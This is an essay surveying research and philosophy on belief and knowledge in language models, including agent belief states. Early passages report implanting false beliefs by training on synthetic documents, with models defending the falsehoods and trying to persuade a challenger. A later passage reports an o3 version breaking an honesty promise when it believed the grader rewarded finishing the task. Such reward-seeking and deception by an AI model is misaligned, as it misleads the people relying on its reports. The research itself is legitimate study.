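The researchers tested whether the models would keep a claim when challenged. They told each model that it had been trained on a false claim and should reason from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude to accept it. More reasoning had no consistent effect on document-trained versions of Qwen3-32B.

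The third measure used probes of the model's internal state. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from documents or a prompt. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, then tested them on a subject left out of the probes' training. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The probes might have picked up on expressions of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages, so detecting an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it.

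Claims that contradicted basic science were much less stable. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called the same law false when asked to criticise a text about it. By Schwitzgebel's conditions, it had no clear belief* about gravity.

These measures show how firmly a model holds a belief, but not how reasonable it is to do so. A model that defends 450°F against someone who keeps pointing out contradictions persists when it should reconsider. The prompted models may have behaved more sensibly, because a few paragraphs of instructions are weak evidence against everything they had learned about cakes.

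*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries a method in between. It trains a model on synthetic documents, each paired with a system message containing the relevant false claim, so that the model learns to treat claims in system messages as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the false beliefs when a user pushed back over several turns. So far, beliefs trained into the weights have been harder to dislodge than beliefs supplied in the context.

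Researchers can use implanted beliefs to find out which goals a model pursues. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work. When the grader rewards helping, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to help. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents to distinguish these aims. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

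With a late training version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, which suggests that the model became more responsive to the grader as training went on. The researchers set the belief themselves because one choice can fit many combinations of belief and desire. They did this through training because a model may disbelieve an odd claim about its grader in a prompt, or suspect a test. Comparing the two versions assumes that both took up the implanted beliefs about equally well.

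### What has the belief

We have been saying that "the model" or "the agent" believes something, but the two can be different. Every instance of the model has the belief about cakes, because it came with the weights. Only an instance that has read the shop's test result believes that the test passed.

Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a thread, which is a series of instances that each receive the conversation so far from the one before. He rules out the weights because they do not change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different ones. He also rules out the hardware because a single server handles many conversations at once and one conversation may move from New York to Texas between replies. He prefers the thread to a single instance because software can switch models partway through a conversation without the user losing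 track of whom they are talking to.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree about that last case. When a new model takes over, it receives the words but not the old model's activations, so it has to compute its own. If the switch happened midway through Claude's line about the rabbit, the new model might plan to end on "habit" instead. They conclude that a conversation with two models contains two successive minds, so the believer is the instance. If the same model moves to another server, it recomputes almost exactly the same activations, and they see no strong reason to think there is a new mind.

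Congdon doubts that either unit is stable. He expects a conversation would stay coherent even if two models took turns writing single tokens, and suggests that threads exist only at the level of one token, if at all. The philosopher Jonathan Birch also denies that anything persists, arguing that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism because it treats the character in the conversation as a projection by the user.

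Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer than a transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 can draw on 64,000 separate signals from earlier tokens. The network can recompute all of them from the transcript and the weights, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. But a small experiment shows that the signals have effects of their own. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to talk as if it were conscious, and altered only the stored activations for its own earlier replies. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original activations and a language model every time with the altered ones, although the words in its context were the same.

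The experiment also shows how much can depend on the persona, the character the model has adopted. Beckmann and Butlin think this character may be the believer, and they offer two versions of this idea. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only as long as one persona lasts within a conversation. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, so the same helpful assistant is present in every conversation where that persona appears. They do not choose between these two views and a third, that the instance is the believer.

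The case for attributing beliefs to personas depends on whether a persona changes what the model represents as true or only what it says. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that prompting a model to play a historical figure leaves its representations of truth largely intact. Training that turned a model broadly malicious changed them more. If this holds generally, the assistant still believes that the Earth is round when it plays the flat-earther, and only a deeper change of persona would produce a different believer.

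A coding agent also keeps notes. In 1998 Andy Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries and trusts without question. They argued that the address in the notebook is already among Otto's beliefs before he looks it up. On similar grounds, the shop's whole system might believe that the bug is fixed because its notes file contains that claim, provided every new instance reads the file and relies on it. A short note alone does not obviously continue one of Chalmers's threads, because the instance that reads it has not received the earlier conversation.

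### When two instances disagree

Suppose one instance of the coding agent has read that the test passed and says that the bug is fixed. Another has read a customer's complaint and says that it is not. The views describe this differently:

| What has the belief | What the disagreement is |
|---|---|
| The weights | One believer with contradictory beliefs, or with no settled belief about the fix |
| A thread or an instance | Two believers who disagree |
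| A persona within one instance | Two believers, either of which a change of persona could replace during its conversation |
| A persona across the whole model | One believer whose separate branches hold contradictory beliefs |
| The system with its notes | One believer whose view depends on what the shared notes contain |

The model-persona view seems to have the strangest result, since it implies that a single mind believes both that the bug is fixed and that it isn't. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes one thing on Monday and the opposite on Friday. In both cases, different experiences explain the different beliefs. But on Friday the person can usually remember Monday's belief and see that one of the two must be wrong. The two instances can't do this unless the harness passes information from one to the other, so it seems better to count two believers for beliefs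 about the shop.

There is less reason to count each instance as a separate believer when the belief comes from training. If every instance of a document-trained model gives 450°F for a cake, one fact about the weights explains all their answers. Some beliefs may therefore belong to the model and others to a single instance. A developer who wants to correct the cake temperature has to retrain the model or override it in every context, but correcting the report about the bug requires reaching the instance that wrote it and any notes it left for the next one.

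## When a model's true belief would count as knowledge

An instance of the coding agent can correctly believe that its code works without knowing it. On the classical analysis of knowledge, the instance lacks justification. An agent knows something if it believes it, the belief is true, and the agent has good enough reason for the belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who met all three conditions only by luck, and most philosophers have since agreed that such people lack knowledge.

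A coding agent can end up in the same position. The shop runs its tests every night and logs the results. On Tuesday the agent opens the log, finds "payment test: passed", and concludes that the current code passes the payment test. This is reasonable, because the log has been accurate for months. But last night's results weren't saved because the disk was full, and the entry, which has no date, is from Sunday. A colleague has rewritten the payment code since then. The new code happens to pass too, so the agent has a justified true belief, but it would have reached the same conclusion if the new code had failed.

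*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a related kind of luck. A recommendation to vectorise a program, so that it processes several numbers at once, came with the prediction that this would make the program faster by speeding up its access to memory. The program did become faster, but not for that reason. One early repair to the classical analysis adds that knowledge must not rest on a false belief. That rules out both this case and the stale log, where the agent falsely assumes that the entry is current. But it is often hard to say which unstated assumptions a language model's conclusion rests on.

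Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) matched five definitions of knowledge to tests researchers could run on language models. The definitions treat knowledge as true belief, justified true belief, a basic state, a product of intellectual virtue, or the ability to predict accurately. They found that, by these definitions, research on language models uses the idea of knowledge inconsistently. Later experiments let researchers examine several of the proposed conditions one at a time.

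### Reliable processes

Under Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises it, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. The believer does not need to have reasons, so a network that cannot explain its answers could have justified beliefs. *Beyond transparency* (2025) adds that reliability is a propensity and not just a track record, so a tester should also ask how the process would do on cases that have not come up yet.

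We can measure a method's reliability by counting how often it gives the right answer, but the result depends on how we describe the method. The agent read the shop's log after a failed save. Reading the log gives the right answer nearly always, but reading it after a failed save does not, and both descriptions fit what the agent did. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

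How reliably a model recalls facts from training also depends on whether we count all facts or only obscure ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say that a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply the fact after reading the original text up to the point where it appears. The model knows the fact, in their terms, only if it usually answers four separate questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). Without written reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro knew 84.6% of the facts it encoded from the most visited fifth of pages, but 63.3% from the least visited fifth.

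*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning models can reach answers they otherwise couldn't by first writing down related facts, but that inventing some of those facts makes a wrong final answer more likely. A tester could check the intermediate facts and, when they are true, treat the recall as a separate, more reliable process.

No matter how finely we divide the processes, a reliable one can still produce a true belief by luck, as happened on Tuesday when the agent relied on the log, which is a good source.

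### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

A belief is safe if the agent could not easily have been wrong when forming it in the same way. A belief based on the stale log is not safe, because the colleague's rewrite could easily have broken the test and the log would still have shown "passed". Requiring safety is less demanding than defining knowledge as truth in every world the agent cannot rule out, because safety ignores far-fetched possibilities.

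To test for safety, we need to change the world without changing what the model sees. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) did this with tables of five candidates. Qwen3-32B had to report whether exactly one candidate qualified and, if so, which one. One field that could change the answer was missing. The instructions defined a missing value as unknown, and a single tool call would have revealed it. Each table had two hidden completions, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong.

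In 21 of 64 such cases, the model named a candidate without enough evidence. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. An ordinary accuracy score would count the eleven right answers as successes, but none of the 21 was safe. When an automatic rule made the model look up the missing value, it corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones, which now had support. In a larger test, Qwen made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 first responses. Gemma 4 31B made none, because it called the tool every time.

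Bronder built both completions into the task, so there was no doubt that the model could easily have been wrong. In real work, someone has to judge which alternatives could easily have happened. That judgment is more open to dispute when a test fails after one rewrite in a thousand than when it fails after every second rewrite.

### Getting the neighbouring facts right

A model may also answer a question correctly every time and get related questions wrong. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose a score that detects this. They collected 2,000 questions whose answers do not change over time, such as who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. Each came with about eight questions on neighbouring facts, which the answer presupposed, implied or was associated with. The score is

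S = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same for its m neighbours. If a model is always right on the main question, and right 90% and 40% of the time on two neighbours, it scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Xu and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, such as other agents giving a wrong answer. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 70.8% on roughly the third of questions with the lowest scores, and to 82.4% on those with the highest. Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B showed similar gaps of about ten points, which the models' perfect consistency had not revealed.

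This score is only loosely a measure of safety. Whether a belief is safe depends on what the agent would believe if the world were slightly different, but Xu and colleagues changed only the questions and the context. The score comes closer to measuring a broader version of safety, which also requires that the agent's method not easily produce false beliefs about similar questions. Philosophers need the broader version for mathematics. If someone guesses that 17 × 3 is 51, that belief could not have been false, because it is true in every possible world, but guessing would soon have produced a mistake on similar questions.

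Even so, the test leaves out facts that change, where recall is most obviously unsafe. If a country replaces its prime minister after a model's training ends, the model will keep naming the old one. The misleading context raises a separate problem, because a model that gives up a right answer after reading a false article may have known the answer until then. People can lose knowledge in the same way.

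### Evidence

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. An agent's obvious evidence is whatever is in its context. We can apply this standard even to a system without beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs, but still treats "Your package arrives Tuesday" as unjustified when the model has no tracking data.

Bronder's method measures whether the evidence supports an answer without knowing the right answer. A program tries every permitted value for the missing field. If different values lead to different correct answers, the visible evidence does not support a firm answer.

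A model should also respond to the evidence it has. Bronder replayed the 33 unsupported claims with three tool replies that differed in a single character. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims when the reply undermined them and kept all 33 when it supported them. A reply with no information changed none of them. Qwen could use the evidence, but it had not looked for it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found less consistent results. Models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but inconsistent when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence, although it should have made no difference.

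Facts from training are harder for an evidentialist to account for. When the agent states that Paris is the capital of France, its context may contain nothing that supports the claim. People also often forget where they learned something, and some evidentialists count the feeling of remembering as evidence. A language model might have an internal counterpart to this feeling, but *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which a model's internal states looked the same whether it had retrieved a right or wrong answer. If those states are the same, the counterpart would support both answers equally.

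The training text itself might also justify a model's belief. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' answers to their training data, points out that studies of what models know rarely check what the models saw in training. Tracing could show whether an answer came from good sources, but it would not give the model evidence in the usual sense, because the model can no longer consult those sources.

### Knowledge as basic

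Timothy Williamson thinks the search for extra conditions is a mistake. He holds that knowledge is a basic mental state that we cannot break down into belief plus other parts, and that we should use it to explain evidence and action. In one of his examples, a burglar spends all night searching a house for a diamond. We explain his persistence better by saying he knew the diamond was there than by saying he had a true belief that it was. If he had believed this only because of a false report that the diamond was under the bed, he would have looked there and left.

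We could test this idea on copies of the coding agent. Suppose some copies ran the payment test themselves and others read the stale log, but all hold the same true belief with equal confidence. We then show every copy the date of the log entry. Only those that relied on the log should withdraw their claim. If knowledge predicts such differences better than truth and confidence together, Williamson has a case for treating knowledge as an explanation in its own right.

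Xu and colleagues' experiment has a similar structure. The answers they compared were all true and almost perfectly consistent, yet the neighbour score helped to predict which ones the model would keep when given misleading context. This result seems to deserve more attention from Williamson's supporters than from defenders of safety, although a critic could say that the score only measures how many other true beliefs the model has.

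A probe could not settle the matter. Williamson holds that whether someone knows something depends partly on the world outside them, so finding that right and wrong recall look the same inside the network would not refute him.

### Testimony from people and from tools

People learn most of what they know from others. A hearer can usually come to know something by trusting a speaker who knows it, though philosophers disagree about whether the hearer also needs independent reasons for trust. A model's training text is largely testimony, and *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can reliably pass on information that others have justified but cannot reflect on that justification themselves.

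For a model's recall to count as knowledge by testimony, the writers of its training text must have known the fact, and the model's answer must depend on what they wrote. Tracing methods could test the second condition. A hearer should also be able to tell good sources from bad, and training gives little assurance that a model can. In Slocum and colleagues' study, models picked up the advice to bake cakes at 450°F from documents that another model had made up.

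Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes how doctors used thermometers and records over the years to correct their idea of a fever, and how those corrections shaped the text that models learn from. But after training, a new discovery about fever can reach the model only through a live source, such as a search tool or a test result.

Some of these sources are themselves language models. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish between tools that observe the world, such as database queries, tools that compute results from observations, and tools that generate claims. They argue that a claim gains no support by passing through another language model, even if the harness labels that model's reply a tool result. They conclude that circular justification is inevitable if a design treats all tool results as observations.

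They are right that two models with the same training may share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But their conclusion is too strong as an account of knowledge. A colleague's word is not an observation either, yet we can learn from it if the colleague knows. Sorting tools by type is also not enough, because the stale log recorded a real observation of code that no longer exists.

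### Answers a model encodes but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge by how well it ranks answers. They pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on how the answers are scored. One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Those probabilities ranked three of eight answer pairs correctly. Scores from asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and scores from a probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly.

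Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output probabilities. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

It is uncertain how much of this is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half did not. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, and the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. These probabilities were biased towards "yes", and moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-weight model, the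 probe had almost no advantage. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write their own answers, ten visible features of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe. Gekhman and colleagues' probe scored written answers, so some of its success may come from such features.

Larger models also fail to state facts they encode. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, the models recalled many of these, but they still could not recall 11% to 12%. When models could not produce an answer unaided, they often recognised it in a multiple-choice question.

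Whether a model knows such facts depends on who or what can use them. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue still knows the name, and it seems fair to say the same of a model that finds the answer after some reasoning or picks it from a list. In the Volvo case, only an outside classifier ranked the answers correctly. If nothing the model says or does depends on the right answer, the model does not believe that answer, so on the classical analysis it cannot know it, even though its weights contain the information.

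A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford imagined a student who keeps giving correct dates in a history quiz while convinced that he is guessing, and argued that the student knows them. This argument does not carry over to Gemma, because the student gives the right answers and Gemma gives a wrong one, "BMW".

### Recalling a fact or reading it

Suppose the coding agent's task depends on how many times the payment library retries a failed charge. The agent could recall from training that the limit is three, or open the settings file of the installed version and read "3". Suppose also that three is correct and that the library uses that file.

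| Theory | Recalled from training | Just read from the file | Better claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | Less reliable for obscure settings | Rarely wrong | Reading |
| Safety | The model would still answer three if a new version had changed the limit | A change would appear in the file | Reading |
| Evidentialism | Nothing in the context supports it | The file is in the context | Reading |
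| Knowledge as basic | May be knowledge if the model learned it from good sources | Close to seeing for oneself | Reading, though both may be knowledge |
| Testimony | Depends on many unnamed writers, who may have described another version | Depends on one identifiable and current source | Reading |

The advantage of searching over recall depends on the kind of fact as well as on the tool. A model's recall of the capital of France is highly reliable, and the answer is unlikely to change soon. Reliabilists and defenders of a safety condition on knowledge would therefore have little reason to prefer a search, which might return a joke page. An evidentialist would still prefer the search because it puts a source in the model's context. Reynolds similarly expects tools to help only where they supply a kind of support that the task needs and the model lacks.

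The agent can check its recollection of the number against the file, but only if the two sources are independent. If an earlier instance wrote "3" in a notes file from memory, a later instance that reads the note is still relying on the same recollection.

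## Keeping an explicit record of belief while acting

A coding agent can look up the payment library's retry limit in one step. But no file states whether customers are still paying twice, so to answer that question the agent has to combine many partial observations and keep track of what remains uncertain. It can do this by keeping an explicit record of its beliefs, updating the record after every step, and using it to choose each action.

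### Hidden states and belief states

Decision theorists model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its main parts are:

- a set of states the environment could be in, where the agent can't see which one is actual;
- a set of actions, with the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a turns state s into state s′;
- a set of observations, with the probability O(o | s′, a) that the agent observes o when action a has led to s′; and
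- a reward for each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. For the shop's agent, the state includes whether the code is correct and whether the test is flaky. Running the test is an action, and "passed" is an observation.

The agent's belief state b gives each possible state a probability. After the agent takes action a and observes o, its new belief state is

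b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is a prediction of how likely s′ is after the action but before the observation. The rest is Bayes' rule with that prediction as the prior.

The formula needs only the old belief state, the latest action and the latest observation, so the agent can discard everything earlier. Karl Johan Åström showed in 1965 that doing so does not make its choices worse. The past affects the future only through the present state, so two histories that lead to the same belief state also give the same probabilities for the results of whatever the agent does next.

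This guarantee depends on the agent having the right values for T and O. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner et al., 2025) notes that in realistic settings these probabilities are usually unavailable or too hard to compute with. If the shop's agent discovers next week that its test is flaky, it will need to know how many times it ran the test, which a bare credence of 0.9 in the fix doesn't record. The agent could have included the test's reliability in the hidden state from the start, but then it would have had more possibilities to track.

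Programs stored explicit beliefs long before language models existed. Belief-desire-intention programs, which draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s, store beliefs, goals and current plans separately. Such a program updates its beliefs from its inputs, picks a goal and commits to a plan, which it drops if it comes to believe the plan can't work. The beliefs are typically plain statements without probabilities, and programmers have to decide in advance what the program can believe. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a looser version of this design in language model agents that keep files of their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language.

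### Looking for a mug

Suppose an agent has to find a mug that is in one of five places. It ranks the places by how likely they are, based on experience, and gives the k-th most likely place a weight of 1/k^1.25. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the first column of probabilities below. The agent then looks in the cupboard and doesn't see the mug.

| Place | Before looking | After, if looks never miss | After, if looks miss one time in five |
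|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Worktop | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Table | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sink | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Drawer | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

If the agent never overlooks a mug, the cupboard's probability drops to zero after it looks there and finds nothing, and the other four probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to 1. Searching from the most likely place to the least likely takes 2.0 looks on average, compared with 3 when searching in random order.

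If the agent overlooks the mug one time in five, a failed look is weaker evidence. The cupboard's probability falls to 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 before rescaling. The other places total 0.50, so the cupboard's new probability is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17. This changes the best order of search. After the agent has looked once in the cupboard, on the worktop and on the table without finding the mug, the cupboard is at 0.31 and the sink at 0.27. The agent should therefore check the cupboard again before it tries the sink, but it would never go back if its notes contained only "cupboard: no mug".

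The mug doesn't move in this example, so the prediction step changes nothing. If there were a 10% chance between looks that somebody had moved the mug to one of the five places at random, the probability that it was in a thoroughly searched cupboard would rise from 0 to 0.02.

### Transcripts and summaries

Most language model agents keep no belief state. They reread the whole transcript of their work at every step, or a summary of it.

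A transcript keeps everything, but it grows with every step until it takes a lot of compute to process or no longer fits in the context, and the useful parts become harder to find. It also contains observations rather than conclusions, so the model has to draw the conclusions again each time. Models get worse at this as an interaction goes on. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. They used probes to read the models' beliefs about the opponent from activations. By the tenth round, the correlation between the changes in these beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule requires had fallen to less than half its initial value.

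Summaries are shorter than the full history but can be wrong. In ABBEL, a method from Lidayan and colleagues, the model first rewrites its belief state in free text, using only the previous belief state, its last action and the result. It then chooses an action from the new belief state alone. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on five tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and a customer service problem. Success was lower than when the models read the full history, by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3.

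Many of the failures came from belief states that contained a mistake or left out something important, which the model then copied from step to step. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for example, a model wrongly concluded that the code could not contain repeated digits. Models also recorded events that had never happened. They corrected themselves when a later observation contradicted the error, but by then they had often wasted too many turns. A model with the full history could catch the mistake sooner and work out the right answer from the original observations.

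The summaries did save space. After 20 steps, they averaged 21% of the full history's length for V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini, which in some games copied every answer it received. R1 also used 62% fewer reasoning tokens to choose its actions, because it no longer began by working out what had been established so far.

### Giving an agent an accurate belief state

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a language model acts better with a good belief state, separately from whether it can write one. The researchers built the belief states with a program that tracked the environment, and the agent could query this program without using up a turn. If the agent asked where the egg was, it received a list of possible places and their probabilities, most likely first.

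Earlier systems mostly gave agents a simulator, which predicts the result of an action. Kumar and colleagues argue that a simulator can hide uncertainty about the present. Suppose a self-driving car wants to change lanes and hasn't checked its blind spot. The simulator may generate a few futures in which the lane always happens to be empty, so the car changes lanes. A query about the blind spot would have shown that its contents were unknown, which is a reason to look first.

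Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each played three text games. ALFWorld involves household chores, ScienceWorld involves simple experiments in a ten-room house, and BabyAI puts the agent in a grid it can only partly see. Each agent played unaided, with belief queries, with a simulator, and with both. The simulator only checked whether a proposed action was possible, so the results provide little evidence about simulators that predict more.

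Agents with both access to beliefs and a simulator beat unaided agents in every case, and usually beat agents with only one of these aids. Sonnet 4.6 could already complete nearly all ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks, so the aids made it only slightly faster there. On BabyAI, which was harder for it, access to beliefs helped substantially. The simulator made little difference, probably because Sonnet rarely attempts impossible actions.

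To test whether the belief program helped only by reminding agents what they had seen, the researchers compared it with a version that remembered every observation but held no probabilities for objects the agent hadn't found. Llama and Qwen consistently did better with the full belief state on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

The researchers also tested whether the probabilities themselves mattered. They changed ALFWorld so that objects appeared in some places more often than others, with the same weights as in the mug example. Some agents received the probabilities, and others received the same list of possible places in random order. Both groups solved about the same number of tasks in the end, but the agents with probabilities solved them sooner.

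These results show that models can use accurate beliefs, but Kumar and colleagues wrote the states, starting probabilities and update rules for each game by hand. In ALFWorld, the starting probabilities came from the game's own rules about where objects can appear. In one task, where the egg was in the garbage can, Sonnet with only the simulator ran out of turns, partly because it searched places where the game never puts eggs. The belief program left those places off its list. Its advantage over plain memory therefore comes from both tracking uncertainty and having the game's placement rules. Giving the plain-memory agents the same rules in their prompt would show how much each contributes.

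### Separate models for belief and action

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write an agent's belief state. The agent has two models. The belief model reads the goal, the old belief state and the new observation, and writes an updated list of short claims about the environment. Each claim carries one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The list must not contain plans. The action model reads the goal, the list and the latest observation, but never the full history.

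The two models train together. The action model earns 1 for finishing a game and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward is

format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) / 4

Format is zero if the list breaks the layout rules, and a zero cancels the other scores. Tracking measures how well the list keeps up with the latest observation. It is the share of new facts that the model added, multiplied by the share of its claims that are still current. A model that adds three of four new facts and leaves one stale claim among ten scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Correctness compares the claims with the true state of the game and gives half credit for a true claim with the wrong label. Diversity is higher when the model spreads its claims evenly over the seven labels. Success depends on whether the agent finishes the game.

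The diversity reward seems questionable. It stops the model from marking everything "confirmed", but an agent that has explored the whole house should mark most things "confirmed", and the reward discourages that.

Singh and colleagues trained the system on one kind of text adventure and tested it on that kind and two others. With Qwen3-4B, it finished 79.3% of games, compared with 74.0% for a model trained to act directly from the transcript. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 72.8% and 58.3%. The amount of text the action model read stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted. But on cooking games, Qwen3-4B did better acting from the transcript, finishing 75.5% compared with 69.0% for the system. Training without the tracking and correctness rewards raised the system's cooking score to 82.0% but lowered its average over the three kinds of game to 75.3%.

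Finer labels raised Qwen3-4B's average by about 14 points, and Qwen2.5-3B's by between four and five, compared with a trained belief model that could use only "confirmed" and "unknown". Qwen3-4B averaged 65.3% with that restricted model. Its average fell to 45.3% when a plain summariser replaced the belief model, but this drop overstates the value of the labels because the summariser had no training for the task.

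The labels were not well calibrated overall. Their average squared error fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by the fourteenth step, still worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, so the problem was at the low end of the scale. Early on, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true. Part of the error comes from the scoring method, which treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero, although the label is supposed to mean that the agent has no evidence.

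### Grading summaries and keeping rival conclusions

Lidayan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to write better free-text belief states. In a game of guessing a three-character code, a program worked out which characters were still possible in each position and rewarded the model only if its belief state matched. The trained model made 9.0 wrong guesses per game. Without this reward it made 10.8, and a model trained with the full history made 9.7.

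Few real tasks have a program that can compute the right belief state. For a task where the model asks a simulated user questions and then writes code, the researchers instead rewarded belief states that let the model reconstruct the user's latest answer. Its code passed 47.9% of the hidden tests, up from 45.5% without the reward. Code from a model with the full history passed 51.9%, but that model used more than twice as much memory. The reward encourages the model to keep information but not to record how sure it is.

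A record that lasts from one session to the next can also keep an agent from correcting a mistaken conclusion. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. The agent saves the note "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on, so it never finds out that the service was only limiting its requests for a few minutes.

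Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, each with its own score. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its score p rises to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − e)

where e is the strength of the evidence as judged by a language model, and the score can never exceed 0.99. If "the service is down" starts at 0.7 and two more timeouts each have a strength of 0.7, the score rises to 0.91 and then 0.97. Evidence for a rival conclusion cuts it to 0.25. When the agent looks up the service, it sees the rival conclusions together with their scores.

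With Qwen3-Next-80B on ALFWorld, BeliefMem completed 58.7% of tasks, and 59.9% when it had only half of the stored experience. The next-best memory system completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%. When researchers planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as a system that stored single conclusions.

BeliefMem is better at keeping alternatives open than at weighing them. Liao and colleagues describe its scores as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities. This fits the formula, which treats every timeout as separate evidence, even if one brief outage caused them all. Unlike Bayes' rule, the formula also ignores how likely the timeouts were if the service was only limiting requests. And one piece of contrary evidence cuts a score to 0.25 regardless of how many timeouts had raised it.

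### Records that other people can check

An explicit record can also help people find out why an agent came to believe something. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe agents need such a record. The paper uses "belief" for a commitment that an agent stores and acts on, and takes no position on whether language models really believe anything. Each entry in the proposed record gives the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence behind it, the reliability of the source, and a score for how easily someone could manipulate the belief.

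In the shop's case, the entry "the double-charge bug is fixed" would list one pass of the payment test as its evidence, marked as having low reliability. The next instance could then see how little supported the claim. The same information would help when several agents work together. If five agents repeat a claim they all took from one web page, the record would show that the claim has one source rather than five.

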